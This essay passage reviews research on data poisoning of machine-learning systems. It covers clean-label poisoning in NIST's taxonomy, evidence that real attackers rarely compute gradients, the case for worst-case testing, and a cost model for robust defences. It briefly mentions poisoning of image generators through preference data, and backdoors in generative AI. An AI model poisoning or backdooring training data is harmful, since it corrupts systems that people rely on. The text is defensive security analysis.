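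The taxonomy's index lists clean-label poisoning only under predictive AI. Under generative AI it has entries for data poisoning and backdoors, but none for clean-label versions of either. For pretraining text this makes sense, since whoever writes the text also supplies the labels. It fits less well with preference data, where Duan and colleagues poisoned image generators while honest raters chose the labels. (NIST announced in June 2025 that a page of the index contained an error, which it would correct in a future edition.)

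Vassilev and colleagues call the clean-label threat model realistic, but they also write that poisoning attacks in general are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training. Both can be true, because an attacker who doesn't need to control labels still has to get poisoned examples into the training data.

Their examples of real poisoning are Tay, the VirusTotal uploads and campaigns in which spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter. They describe the uploads as an attempt to cause misclassification, although the uploader's motive is unknown. They don't mention a real case in which someone optimised correctly labelled poison.

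### Do real attackers behave like the ones in research papers?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers study attackers who are too sophisticated. Most of the attacks they study on image classifiers, for example, rely on gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and at security companies, say that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, usually guesswork or a familiar trick.

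They examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% focused on images. In slides for a 2023 talk, they add that only three papers gave a cost in money and none counted the attacker's own labour.

They also looked for real attacks that used gradients and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks that people had used for decades. In a contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

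This is reasonable evidence about attackers who try to get past a finished model, but it doesn't cover poisoning. The slides also concede "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about finished models that detect network intrusions, which outsiders can't normally query.

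The argument is harder to apply to clean-label poisoning, because an attacker who can't add the target with a false label may have more reason to optimise the poison. But some attacks with correct labels, including Checkerboard and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, don't use gradients.

The cost of the optimisation may not be what stops attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that for criminals the optimisation "is not the expensive part". It costs more to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature. The same may be true of poisoning a malware detector, which can take thousands of working files.

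### The case for worst-case tests

Researchers who study powerful attackers reply that a system shouldn't depend on its design staying secret, and that nobody can rule out a more capable attacker in future. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that testing against attackers who know everything about a system helps measure its worst-case vulnerability and evaluate defences. A defence that stops every attack such an attacker could make also stops weaker attackers. The vote in Deep Partition Aggregation gives a guarantee of this kind. But a powerful attacker's success doesn't show that a real attacker would succeed.

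Clean-label experiments often assume an attacker who knows a lot about the model but has no influence over labels. In the original feature-collision attack, for example, the attacker knows the model's parameters. Such an attacker would be unusual unless the target company reuses a public model, because an insider who can read the parameters may well be able to change the labels too. The experiment is still useful for finding weaknesses in a model, but it doesn't represent a likely attacker.

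Worst-case tests also don't tell a company how much to spend on protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay for models that resist attacks. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. Suppose that a fraction p of all predictions are under attack, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

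$$z = pA$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are under attack, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, ignoring the extra cost of training it.

Raff and colleagues point out that an error caused by an attacker can cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the models break even when

$$k = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

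A targeted poisoning attack may affect only one prediction in a million. In that case, k is about 56,000 for a defence that lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. A company might accept that loss of accuracy to prevent an error that could let malware into a hospital, but not to prevent one that would send a newsletter to the spam folder. Filters that lower accuracy only slightly are much easier to justify.

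Raff and colleagues also favour protection that doesn't involve changing the model, and mention cryptographic signatures as a way to reduce the risk of poisoning. A signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it, but it would not help against a stranger who supplied a file that was already poisoned. Raff and colleagues still see separate value in studying powerful attackers to learn what models can withstand in a laboratory.

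### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys reports how often outsiders can supply a system's inputs but not its labels. Grosse and colleagues separate control of inputs from control of labels when they describe research attacks, but none of their 43 questions is about who assigns the labels. They did ask whether third parties could access the training data, but "access" might mean only the ability to read it.

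Their questions therefore can't distinguish between some very different systems. Suppose two companies each take 30% of their training pictures from the web. One pays annotators to label them, and the other uses the captions that came with the pictures. Both would give the same answers, but an outsider could control the labels only at the second company. A third company that trains a spam filter on its customers' mail might truthfully answer that none of its data comes from public sources, although anyone can send its customers an email.
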